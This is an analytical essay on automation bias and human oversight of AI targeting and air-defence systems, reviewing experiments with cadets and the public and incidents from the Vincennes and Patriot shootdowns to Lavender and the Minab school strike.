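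After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten test rounds. They had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly obscured aircraft and give an answer. In most rounds, they then received advice labeled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, using two quiz questions, exposure to AI in the news and elsewhere, programming experience, and use of common AI applications. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding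 of it.

The curve shows how much people relied on AI, and only some of that reliance is bias. It counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, which good advice should produce. People with a strong AI background may have used the advice better as well as less often. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that were correct rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased.

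The high end of the curve is also based on few people. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The claim that a little knowledge increases reliance is therefore better supported than the claim about experts.

Most participants were also bad at the task. They got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, and guessing would give 2.5. It is reasonable for someone who is practically guessing to take advice. People who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for people who got none right.

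### The West Point study

Future officers might behave differently from the public because they are used to following procedures or because they know how serious a mistake could be. For *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course on international relations, and 236 completed the experiment. They compared these cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

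Kahn and colleagues measured errors using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice against a guide. They counted it as automation bias when someone changed their answer to match wrong AI advice, and as algorithm aversion when someone did not follow correct advice.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
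| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first and last percentages for wrong advice differ because they cover different sets of rounds. The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was correct and no one could make this error. The researchers' regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups, used only rounds with wrong advice. Counting only those rounds roughly doubles the rates, to 7.8 percent for cadets (20 errors in about 258 rounds) and 18.0 percent for the public (143 in about 796), close to the regression's estimates.

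The higher figures are more relevant to oversight because they are estimates of what happens when the machine is wrong. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The figures for aversion are much less informative. If the advice was correct in only half of the rounds, then 44 or 45 percent of all rounds would mean that people rejected about nine-tenths of the correct advice, which is hard to believe. The count probably includes rounds in which the advice confirmed an answer that was already right, so people had nothing to change.

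Accuracy in the practice rounds allows a rough correction. Cadets were right in 77 percent of those rounds. If their first answers in the test were equally accurate, correct advice contradicted them in about 59 rounds, and they changed their answer in 29, or about half. The public was right in 52 percent of practice rounds, and the same calculation suggests that they changed their answer in 78 of about 382 such rounds, or a fifth. By this estimate, cadets were considerably better than the public at accepting good advice, although Kahn and colleagues conclude that they were no better. Cadets were probably somewhat less accurate under time pressure than in practice, but they would still have accepted a larger share of good advice than the public unless their first answers were little better than guesses.

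### What the West Point study leaves open

Part of the gap between cadets and the public may reflect the cadets' greater skill at recognising aircraft. The public scored 52 percent in practice, which is close to guessing, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own answer to the algorithm's. The gap remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

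Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI explain the difference between cadets and the public, though they say they can't prove it. Their regression gives little support to the role of AI education. Cadets had a stronger AI background than the public, but AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the regression controlled for group.

The public survey took place in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and the cadet survey in 2025. The researchers argue that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. This is true, but trust in an algorithm's advice might depend on it, and young people in 2025 had much more experience of convincing AI answers that turned out to be false.

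The participants were also cadets, not serving operators. They did ten rounds of an online task in about 12 minutes, for a small amount of course credit, with no lives at stake. A real operator may be more careful because of the stakes, or less careful on a night shift after weeks of correct advice. The experiment couldn't test the effect of a long run of correct advice, because the advice was wrong about half the time and participants got no feedback on it.

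The experiment also did not measure errors of omission. Participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice, so no one had a chance to notice something the system had failed to flag. This gap matters most for an operator on the loop, whose job is largely to notice problems without a prompt.

### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher rates of deference. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each image as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill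 children.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to kill | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but this general warning was not enough to stop them from trusting it. In the online experiment, people rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, although its answers were effectively random. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answers 67.9 percent of the time for a humanoid robot that spoke and gestured, and 65.1 percent for a machine that answered in a text box. They kept correct first answers more often than wrong ones, and were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the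 reverse.

The rates in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments cover only cases in which the robot disagreed, so they are not directly comparable with West Point's. Judging again by practice scores, wrong advice at West Point overturned perhaps 10 percent of the cadets' correct first answers and 35 percent of the public's, both still well below the rates in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments.

Whether people catch the machine's mistakes may depend on whether they can check its answers. In the easier West Point rounds, people could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only their memory of a symbol that had vanished. In both of Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, people who changed their answers had been less confident to begin with. An operator who can replay the sensor recording is in a better position to catch a mistake than one who saw it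 for a second, even if both have the same controls.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures and that future studies should include military and police personnel. The experiments are good evidence that people under uncertainty readily defer to a machine on a grave question, but they give little indication of how often a trained targeting officer would do so.

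### Serving soldiers and officers

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest recent study of military personnel, tested a detailed replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), its two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, rather than the automation bias that many people fear.

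A Carnegie Endowment for International Peace essay (2026), which appears to describe the same experiments, gives the comparison behind this result: participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The essay argues that people often claim without evidence that automation bias affects targeting, and that repeating this assumption could make it conventional wisdom.

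This study is an important corrective to the experiments in which students remembered symbols, because its participants and interface were much closer to those in real military use. But people can distrust software without catching its errors. An officer who rejects a third of all recommendations at random prevents a third of the wrong strikes and also a third of the right ones. To show that people oversee such a system well, an experiment would have to find that they reject its wrong recommendations more often than its right ones. Preferring intelligence from human sources could also be a mistake if those sources are less accurate than the software.

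Civilian research gives some support to the idea that professionals are less likely than volunteers to trust AI too much. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine had paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they may sometimes accept an AI's answer to save time rather than because they trust it.

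Expertise is not complete protection, though. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine were experts doing their own job.

Other studies of military personnel measure attitudes, which are less direct evidence. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reported that US service members had doubts about teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a major rival. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. Officers trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was precise, left people some control and came under international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. A survey of attitudes can't show what an officer does when a particular recommendation is wrong. Even officers who seem unlikely to accept whatever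 a computer tells them might follow a bad recommendation, just as pilots in the simulator shut down a healthy engine without wanting to.

In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked on simulated command tasks for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced a dilemma with five options that traded soldiers' lives against civilians'. The adviser recommended minimising total deaths, even at the expense of civilians, and 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human.

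The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their choice again. The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so the study doesn't measure automation bias. But it suggests that people defer to machines partly because they defer to any adviser. In the aircraft experiment, too, cadets changed their answers at nearly the same rate for the AI and the human analyst. A human analyst might therefore sway a commander about as easily as software would.

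Researchers are still working out how to study these questions under realistic conditions. After a pilot study, a team working with the Australian Army Research Centre recommended more rigorous and controlled experiments on AI-supported decisions in battlefield settings, then ran an experiment on how people choose between options. None of the recent experiments described here followed operators through weeks of real work with a system that was almost always right, the conditions in which the aviation research predicts the most trouble.

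### Training

Armed forces usually respond to automation bias with training. Training may explain the West Point results, but the academy may also attract people who trust their own judgment. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that brief training carries a risk. If people with a little knowledge of AI rely on it more than people with none, a one-hour introduction might increase reliance without teaching anyone to recognise errors. But their survey compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show how taking a course affects a person.

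People seem to check a machine more carefully after seeing it fail than after being warned that it might. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to manage a simulated technical system with the help of a diagnostic aid. Some saw the aid fail during practice, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen it fail later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, although they still didn't check everything they should have. The sample is small, but the finding fits the robot experiments, where a verbal warning had little effect.

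Training individual operators also can't correct bad procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's standard procedures are to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation rather than from operator bias.

### Stating how confident to be

A label that shows how well a system has performed could help people decide when to rely on it. In the aircraft experiments, the survey described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still in training. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds with the well-tested advisers and 4.6 percent with the others. Among young members of the public, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

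Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets have well-calibrated trust. Paying attention to test results is a good habit in real life, but in the experiment the advice was right or wrong at random regardless of the label, so responding to the label couldn't make anyone more accurate. The result also means that a misleading label would mislead cadets more than it would the public. For example, if a supplier tests a classifier in the desert and an army uses it in a forest, labelling it "extensively tested" could do harm.

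Labels also have little effect on people who distrust AI in general. In the nine-country survey, people with below-average trust paid little attention to how well-tested the algorithm was, while those with above-average trust responded to it. An accuracy figure alone may therefore have no effect on a doubtful operator.

### Judging first

Another remedy is to make people reach their own judgment before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the recommendation appears, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced people's overreliance on AI when they planned healthy meals.

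However, all the participants in the robot and aircraft experiments gave their own answer before they received any advice, and many still abandoned it. No comparison group saw the advice first, so answering first may still have helped, but it is not enough when people are unsure of their answer. It might work better if operators also had to write down a reason, such as "on the helicopter's scheduled route", so that they had something to check the advice against. Writing a reason would take time, so this suits planned strikes better than missile defence.

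### Explanations

Explanations address algorithm aversion (rejecting a machine's good advice) more clearly than automation bias (accepting too much of its advice). In *Black Box Warfare*, adding explanations to the targeting software reduced aversion and led personnel to evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully. But explanations could worsen automation bias if they make people more willing to accept recommendations.

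The design of an explanation also affects whether people catch mistakes. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that the best measures against automation bias encourage people to verify advice independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The explanation "hostile, because its speed and shape match known drones" mostly repeats the verdict. "No transponder signal, and no flight plan for this route in a list last updated at 14:00" gives the base's operator two facts to check and shows that the list may be out of date.

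### Alerts and time without the machine

Carmakers have tried to fight complacency with alerts. After investigations into crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023 for a software update that made warnings more prominent and could suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that drivers could ignore the instructions, that the effect was unclear, and that regulators opened a new investigation four months later. An alert can get a person to look back at the screen, but they still have to work out what they missed.

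A commander might turn the software off from time to time so that operators keep their skills. This seems worthwhile, but it may not undo habits they have already learned from it. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its characteristic errors after it was removed, and in one experiment those errors did not decline with further practice. An operator who has spent months agreeing with a classifier is therefore a poor choice to audit it, and someone who has never used it would be more independent.

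### Planted errors

An army could also insert known mistakes into the system's recommendations. Airports do this with baggage screeners by occasionally adding the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a harmless bag. At the base, the software might sometimes label a recorded helicopter track as hostile while blocking any launch. Operators would then see errors more often than the system makes real ones, which should counteract some of the complacency that comes with a reliable system.

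Commanders could also use planted errors to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. If a reviewer catches 15 out of 20, the best estimate of their detection rate is 75 percent, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of about 51 to 91 percent. A unit that pooled the results of ten reviewers would have a much more precise estimate for the group. If it also planted correct but surprising recommendations, it could find out whether reviewers are recognising errors or just rejecting anything unusual.

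Planting errors could make operators hesitate during a real attack if they suspect a test, so the base would have to stop the practice when an attack is likely. The planted errors also have to resemble the software's real mistakes, and testers can only copy the kinds of failure they already know about. A reviewer who catches every fake helicopter might still miss the classifier's error on an ambulance seen from an angle that wasn't in its training data.

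## What has happened when people supervised such systems in war?

An experimenter knows the right answer in advance, but people investigating a mistake in war have to reconstruct what the screen showed and what the crew believed, often from witnesses with reasons to defend themselves. The best-known cases are also a skewed sample, because they became public when civilians or friendly aircrew died, and nobody investigates the cases where an operator checked again and held fire. The known cases therefore show how supervision fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

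### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. The Navy's official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare the system's recordings with what the crew remembered.

The recordings showed an aircraft climbing through about 12,000 feet at about 380 knots. Its transponder, a radio that answers radar signals with a code, was replying in a mode that airliners use. But several crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. One also reported a transponder signal associated with Iran's F-14 fighters, though the recordings contained no such signal from the airliner. According to the inquiry, this crew member had probably left his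 equipment trained on the airport at Bandar Abbas, which military aircraft also used.

The crew could not easily see that the airliner was climbing, because the large screens in front of the captain showed its position but not its altitude. To check, someone had to read the altitude on a small display, wait, and read it again. The airliner took about seven minutes to reach 12,000 feet, so two readings half a minute apart would have differed by roughly 850 feet. A petty officer checked a list of scheduled flights but failed to find this one, which had left 27 minutes late.

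The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds from first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat. That would be a long time in missile defence, but he was also directing a gun battle with Iranian boats, and the airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita add that an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier, and that intelligence pointed to an attack that weekend. The inquiry thought that stress and expectation had probably led crew members to distort the data without realising it.

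Researchers disagree about what kind of human error this was. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information Aegis gave them. The West Point study by Kahn and colleagues describes the crew as rejecting the system's output, an example of algorithm aversion. The first description fits the evidence better, because there is no sign that anyone read the climb correctly and then rejected that information.

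Both works also say Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, which slightly overstates what the system did. Military aircraft can use the same transponder mode, and the crew assigned the identity themselves. They first labeled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" because it had taken off from an Iranian airfield that fighters used. Aegis had recorded good evidence that the aircraft was an airliner, but it had not given the crew that conclusion to reject.

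Iran maintained that the attack was deliberate. The American inquiry concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he received. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged the same aircraft harmless, and he later criticised the Vincennes in print for its aggressiveness. In 1992 Admiral William Crowe, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the time of the attack, acknowledged that the cruiser had been in Iranian waters, a fact missing from the published inquiry. The United States paid compensation in 1996 without accepting liability.

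### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air-defence system, can divide decisions between software and crew in much the same ways as Aegis. In manual identification, people judge whether an aircraft is hostile. In semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks threats and a person fires, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it, so the human is on the loop.

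During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot's software misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew saw a missile symbol heading for their position, and the aircraft did not answer the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft. The crew could not check this against a wider radar picture because their battery had no working link to its battalion headquarters.

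According to the British board of inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. The board could not establish why the Tornado failed to answer, though it suspected a power failure on board. It also criticised the software's classification rules, which covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the few that Iraq might have had.

On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 after the system falsely reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* that crews had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution after the loss of the Tornado. When the false track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently meaning only to prepare them. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. If this account is right, the crew could control whether the system fired but had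 lost track of what their command would do.

In the third incident of that war, an American pilot took a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and attacked it. Nobody died.

Friendly aircraft so outnumbered Iraqi missiles that even very accurate software would have raised a high proportion of false alarms. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties during the invasion, and Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on only 1 in 10,000 flights, it would have reported about four false missiles in addition to the nine real ones. Roughly 30 percent of the reported missiles would then have been friendly aircraft. A crew who knew only that the software was 99.99 percent accurate would have trusted its missile alerts far too much.

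In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that the board described the incidents with the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. The incidents involved both human and mechanical failures. The board found Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software badly suited to the mission.

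### Why the Army and the Navy had opposite problems

In their comparison for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that the two services developed opposite habits in using similar systems.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred role of the machine | Engage automatically | Support decisions by the crew |
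| Guidance | Automatic engagement is the default (2002) | Identification equipment may be faulty (1991) |
| People's work | Rote drills that leave little room for judgment | Several qualified sailors identify each aircraft, even in autonomous modes |
| Error that killed people | Trusting a wrong classification | Misreading data that were correct |

The Army chose its default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision. But operators kept the same habits when they had more time to decide. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. If an operator always confirms, a semi-automatic system works like an automatic one with a slight delay.

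CSET also traces the Army's trust to Patriot's "consistent success" in the 1991 Gulf War. But Congress's watchdog found in 1992 that only about 9 percent of the engagements had strong evidence of a destroyed warhead. Crews in 2003 may therefore have trusted the system partly because its success in 1991 had been overstated.

The comparison rests on one disaster for the Navy and a few weeks of war for the Army, which is too little evidence to tell which approach is safer. The Navy manual also dates from three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it may not reflect how that crew trained. Its sceptical approach to machines does not necessarily lead crews to hold fire. It instructs sailors to send aircraft to look at a contact that does not reply correctly, but to assume the contact is an enemy if time is short, so a crew with little time would treat an airliner with a broken transponder as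 hostile.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

In Israel's war in Gaza, intelligence officers at desks supervised decision-support systems that produced possible targets. One system, Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures. Another, Lavender, searches intelligence data for suspected members of armed groups.

The most serious allegations come from an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli-Palestinian outlets that interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers described a system that had listed up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that in the first weeks of the war they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, even though an earlier check of a sample had suggested that about one identification in ten was wrong.

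One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At half an hour each, the same list would take 18,500 hours. Checking the target's sex would catch only some of the errors. It would reveal that a militant's phone now belonged to his sister, but it would miss a policeman misidentified because his calls and movements resembled a militant's, which was one of the mistakes the officers described.

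The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. Both accounts of this review could be accurate, since the military described the required procedure and the officers described what they did. But the accounts conflict on whether the software itself labelled people as suspected militants.

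Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect. In a footnote to their West Point study, they cite reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin from later in 2024 and attribute the results to the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They address the controversy only briefly because they consider it outside the scope of their paper.

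A change in the accepted confidence level can matter more than anything a reviewer does. Suppose software scores people from 0 to 1, and the scores turn out as follows:

- 20,000 people score above 0.9, and 95 percent of them are fighters.
- Another 20,000 score between 0.7 and 0.9, and 75 percent of them are fighters.

A commander who accepts only scores above 0.9 gets a list of 20,000 names, of which 1,000 are mistakes. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 doubles the list to 40,000 names but raises the number of mistakes to 6,000. The extra mistakes come from the commander's choice of threshold. The software has not changed, and the officers reviewing the list may be as careful as before.

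This explanation doesn't rule out hasty reviews, because a lower threshold produces more names and the same staff can then give each one less attention. Commanders also decide separately how much harm to bystanders they will accept, and identifying the target correctly does not protect those bystanders. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued at the start of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike.

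Records could settle most of what remains in dispute. Logs of when an officer opened each file, what they looked at and how often they rejected a name could show whether 20-second reviews were normal, rare or invented. Israel has not published such logs.

### Maven and the first day of the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within a week, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The campaign's commander called it nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003.

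A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. This rate shows how heavy the workload was, but not how long anyone spent on a particular target, because many officers can work at once and they can start before the war does. For example, fifty officers who each spent half an hour per target could review 1,000 targets in ten hours.

Planners had less opportunity to prepare later targets in advance. CSET cites an 11 March briefing that put the total at 5,500 targets, or about 450 a day after the first day. Planners had to prepare at least some of those later targets during the fighting.

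The main software used in this work was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders and helps staff prepare lists of proposed targets. In a demonstration several years earlier, an Army corps used it to do with 20 people what had taken about 2,000 in 2003. With a staff that small, far fewer people see each target and might notice something odd about it.

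Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. If a person still makes the final decision, the time saved comes from the steps before it, which include much of the checking that informs that decision.

### The school in Minab

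On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. In the latest official findings, a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council reported in September that the attack killed more than 150 people, including about 120 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story. These figures rest on statements by Iranian officials. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported that Iranian tolls in March had ranged from 168 to 180. The Pentagon has not published its own count.

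The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how the school became a target, based on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. Years earlier, analysts had correctly recorded the site as a military compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Part of it later became a school, but nobody updated the record. Planners entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

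Someone who looked at the site could have seen that the school had been separated from the base. Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances divided the two by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes an image from 1 December 2025, three months before the strike, in which people are visible in front of the school.

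One American analyst did notice changes in 2019, but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database for targeting. People who relied on that database couldn't see the note.

Nobody has reported how long anyone spent on the Minab site. The officials said that Maven cut the time needed to prepare lists of proposed targets from hours to several minutes. The administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault also left less time to finalise them. Accounts of the strike itself also differ. A photo caption carried by Fox News refers to two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* quotes a munitions specialist who thought that the weapons hit the school and the compound at the same time or nearly so. Commanders may have had a chance to stop a second attack if the caption is right, but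 almost none if the specialist is.

Central Command made the decision, but no individual has been publicly identified as responsible. Targets normally pass through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. In response to the strike, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged militaries not to base targeting decisions solely on AI-generated recommendations. A process involving that many people would formally meet this demand but could still lead to a strike that destroys a school.

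Several reviews are better than one only if the reviewers look at different evidence. If five people each have a 50 percent chance of catching a wrong target and their checks are independent, all five will miss it only about 3 percent of the time (0.5^5). If all five rely on the same outdated record and nobody looks further, they will miss it every time.

The Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm might have looked further. They map civilian life around a target and suggest ways to attack that are less dangerous to civilians. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut such teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory, and the officials were unsure whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

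### Was AI to blame?

The officials said that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, this was an error of omission. But the officials were unnamed, the inquiry they described is unpublished, and they also cited old intelligence, rushed planning and staff cuts. Their account doesn't show that AI caused the strike, and nobody has suggested that Maven chose the target and fired by itself.

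Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that there is no evidence its software was at fault, and that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence. After the strike, the company gave Maven new functions that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. This suggests that Maven previously lacked a check that some of its users were counting on. If so, the software may have worked as designed, and the failure was that users did not know the check was missing.

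The new functions have reportedly caught some anomalies already. They also give users a better reason to expect a warning, which could make them more complacent.

According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, the UN mission found that the United States relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. In its view, the failure went beyond negligence to recklessness because American forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

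This differs from the Pentagon inquiry's account. An outdated database entry could mislead people who never thought about the site's current use. A report that a commander was there would mean someone had considered recent intelligence about the site, which would make the failure to look at recent pictures harder to excuse. Both accounts could be true if planners believed the commander was visiting a base that their records still showed. Reasonable grounds are a lower standard than the proof a criminal court would need.

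The Pentagon could resolve much of this by publishing its investigation. Officials said it had been nearly complete for months, but in October Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It does not appear to have been published by early December. Both the House and Senate defence bills contain provisions meant to force its release. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

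Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab case supports the warning, although speed was only part of the problem. The school had been visible from space for almost a decade, and a slower review of the same database entry could have reached the same wrong answer.

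### Machine, operator, procedure or command?

Not every disaster can be blamed on the machine or the last person who used it, so the table separates four kinds of failure. Allegations are marked as such.

| Case | Machine | Operator | Procedure | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Recorded the climb but displayed it poorly | Misreported the altitude and the transponder signal | Assumed an unknown aircraft from an Iranian airfield was hostile | Took the ship into a gun battle in Iranian waters |
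| Patriot | Classified friendly aircraft as missiles | Accepted the classification | Made automatic engagement the default and trained by rote | Fielded a battery with no link to its headquarters |
| Gaza | Wrong about one time in ten (alleged) | Reviewed targets in about 20 seconds (alleged, denied) | Did not require officers to examine the evidence (alleged, denied) | Accepted low confidence or high civilian harm (reported) |
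| Minab | No malfunction established | Expected Maven to flag old data (alleged) | Kept the analyst's warning out of the targeting database | Compressed the planning and cut the civilian-harm staff |

Patriot is the only clear case in which the software misidentified what it was tracking. Better classifiers might have saved the three aircrew, but they would have done little to help the passengers on Flight 655, because the system already held the evidence that could have saved them.

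The columns also affect one another. A commander who asks for 1,000 targets in a day partly decides how carefully the staff can check each one. If an analyst then misses a school, "operator error" accurately describes the last step, but disciplining that analyst would do little to prevent another miss, because the next analyst would have the same database and the same deadline.

Some of the most useful fixes have little to do with the moment when someone approves an attack. The crew of the Vincennes needed a display that showed whether an aircraft was climbing, and the unit that shot down the Tornado needed a radio link. In the Minab case, a person had noted the change almost seven years before the missiles were launched, and the military needed a way to get that note to the people choosing targets.

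## When does human approval amount to real control?

The captain of the Vincennes decided to fire on Flight 655, and Central Command approved the strike on the school in Minab. A human was in the loop both times, but neither decision matched the facts about the target. Whether an approval amounts to control depends on what the person could know and change, and on how much other people and software had already decided.

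### Definitions of meaningful human control

States haven't agreed on what meaningful human control is. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) compares four proposals. The table applies them to a case where the base's interceptor launches by itself and a trained operator has two seconds to abort.

| Proposed by | Main requirements | Does the interceptor meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control, 2014 | Full awareness of the target area, active thought and time to deliberate, a quick way to abort | No |
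| Center for a New American Security, 2015 | Horowitz and Scharre's conditions: an informed decision, enough information, a tested weapon and trained operators | Possibly, if switching the system on is the decision that counts |
| Article 36, a campaign group, 2016 | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information, timely judgment and a chance to intervene, accountability | Probably not |
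| International Committee of the Red Cross, 2017 | Predictability, supervision with the ability to intervene, limits on tasks, targets, place and time, an operator who understands the weapon and its surroundings | Probably not |

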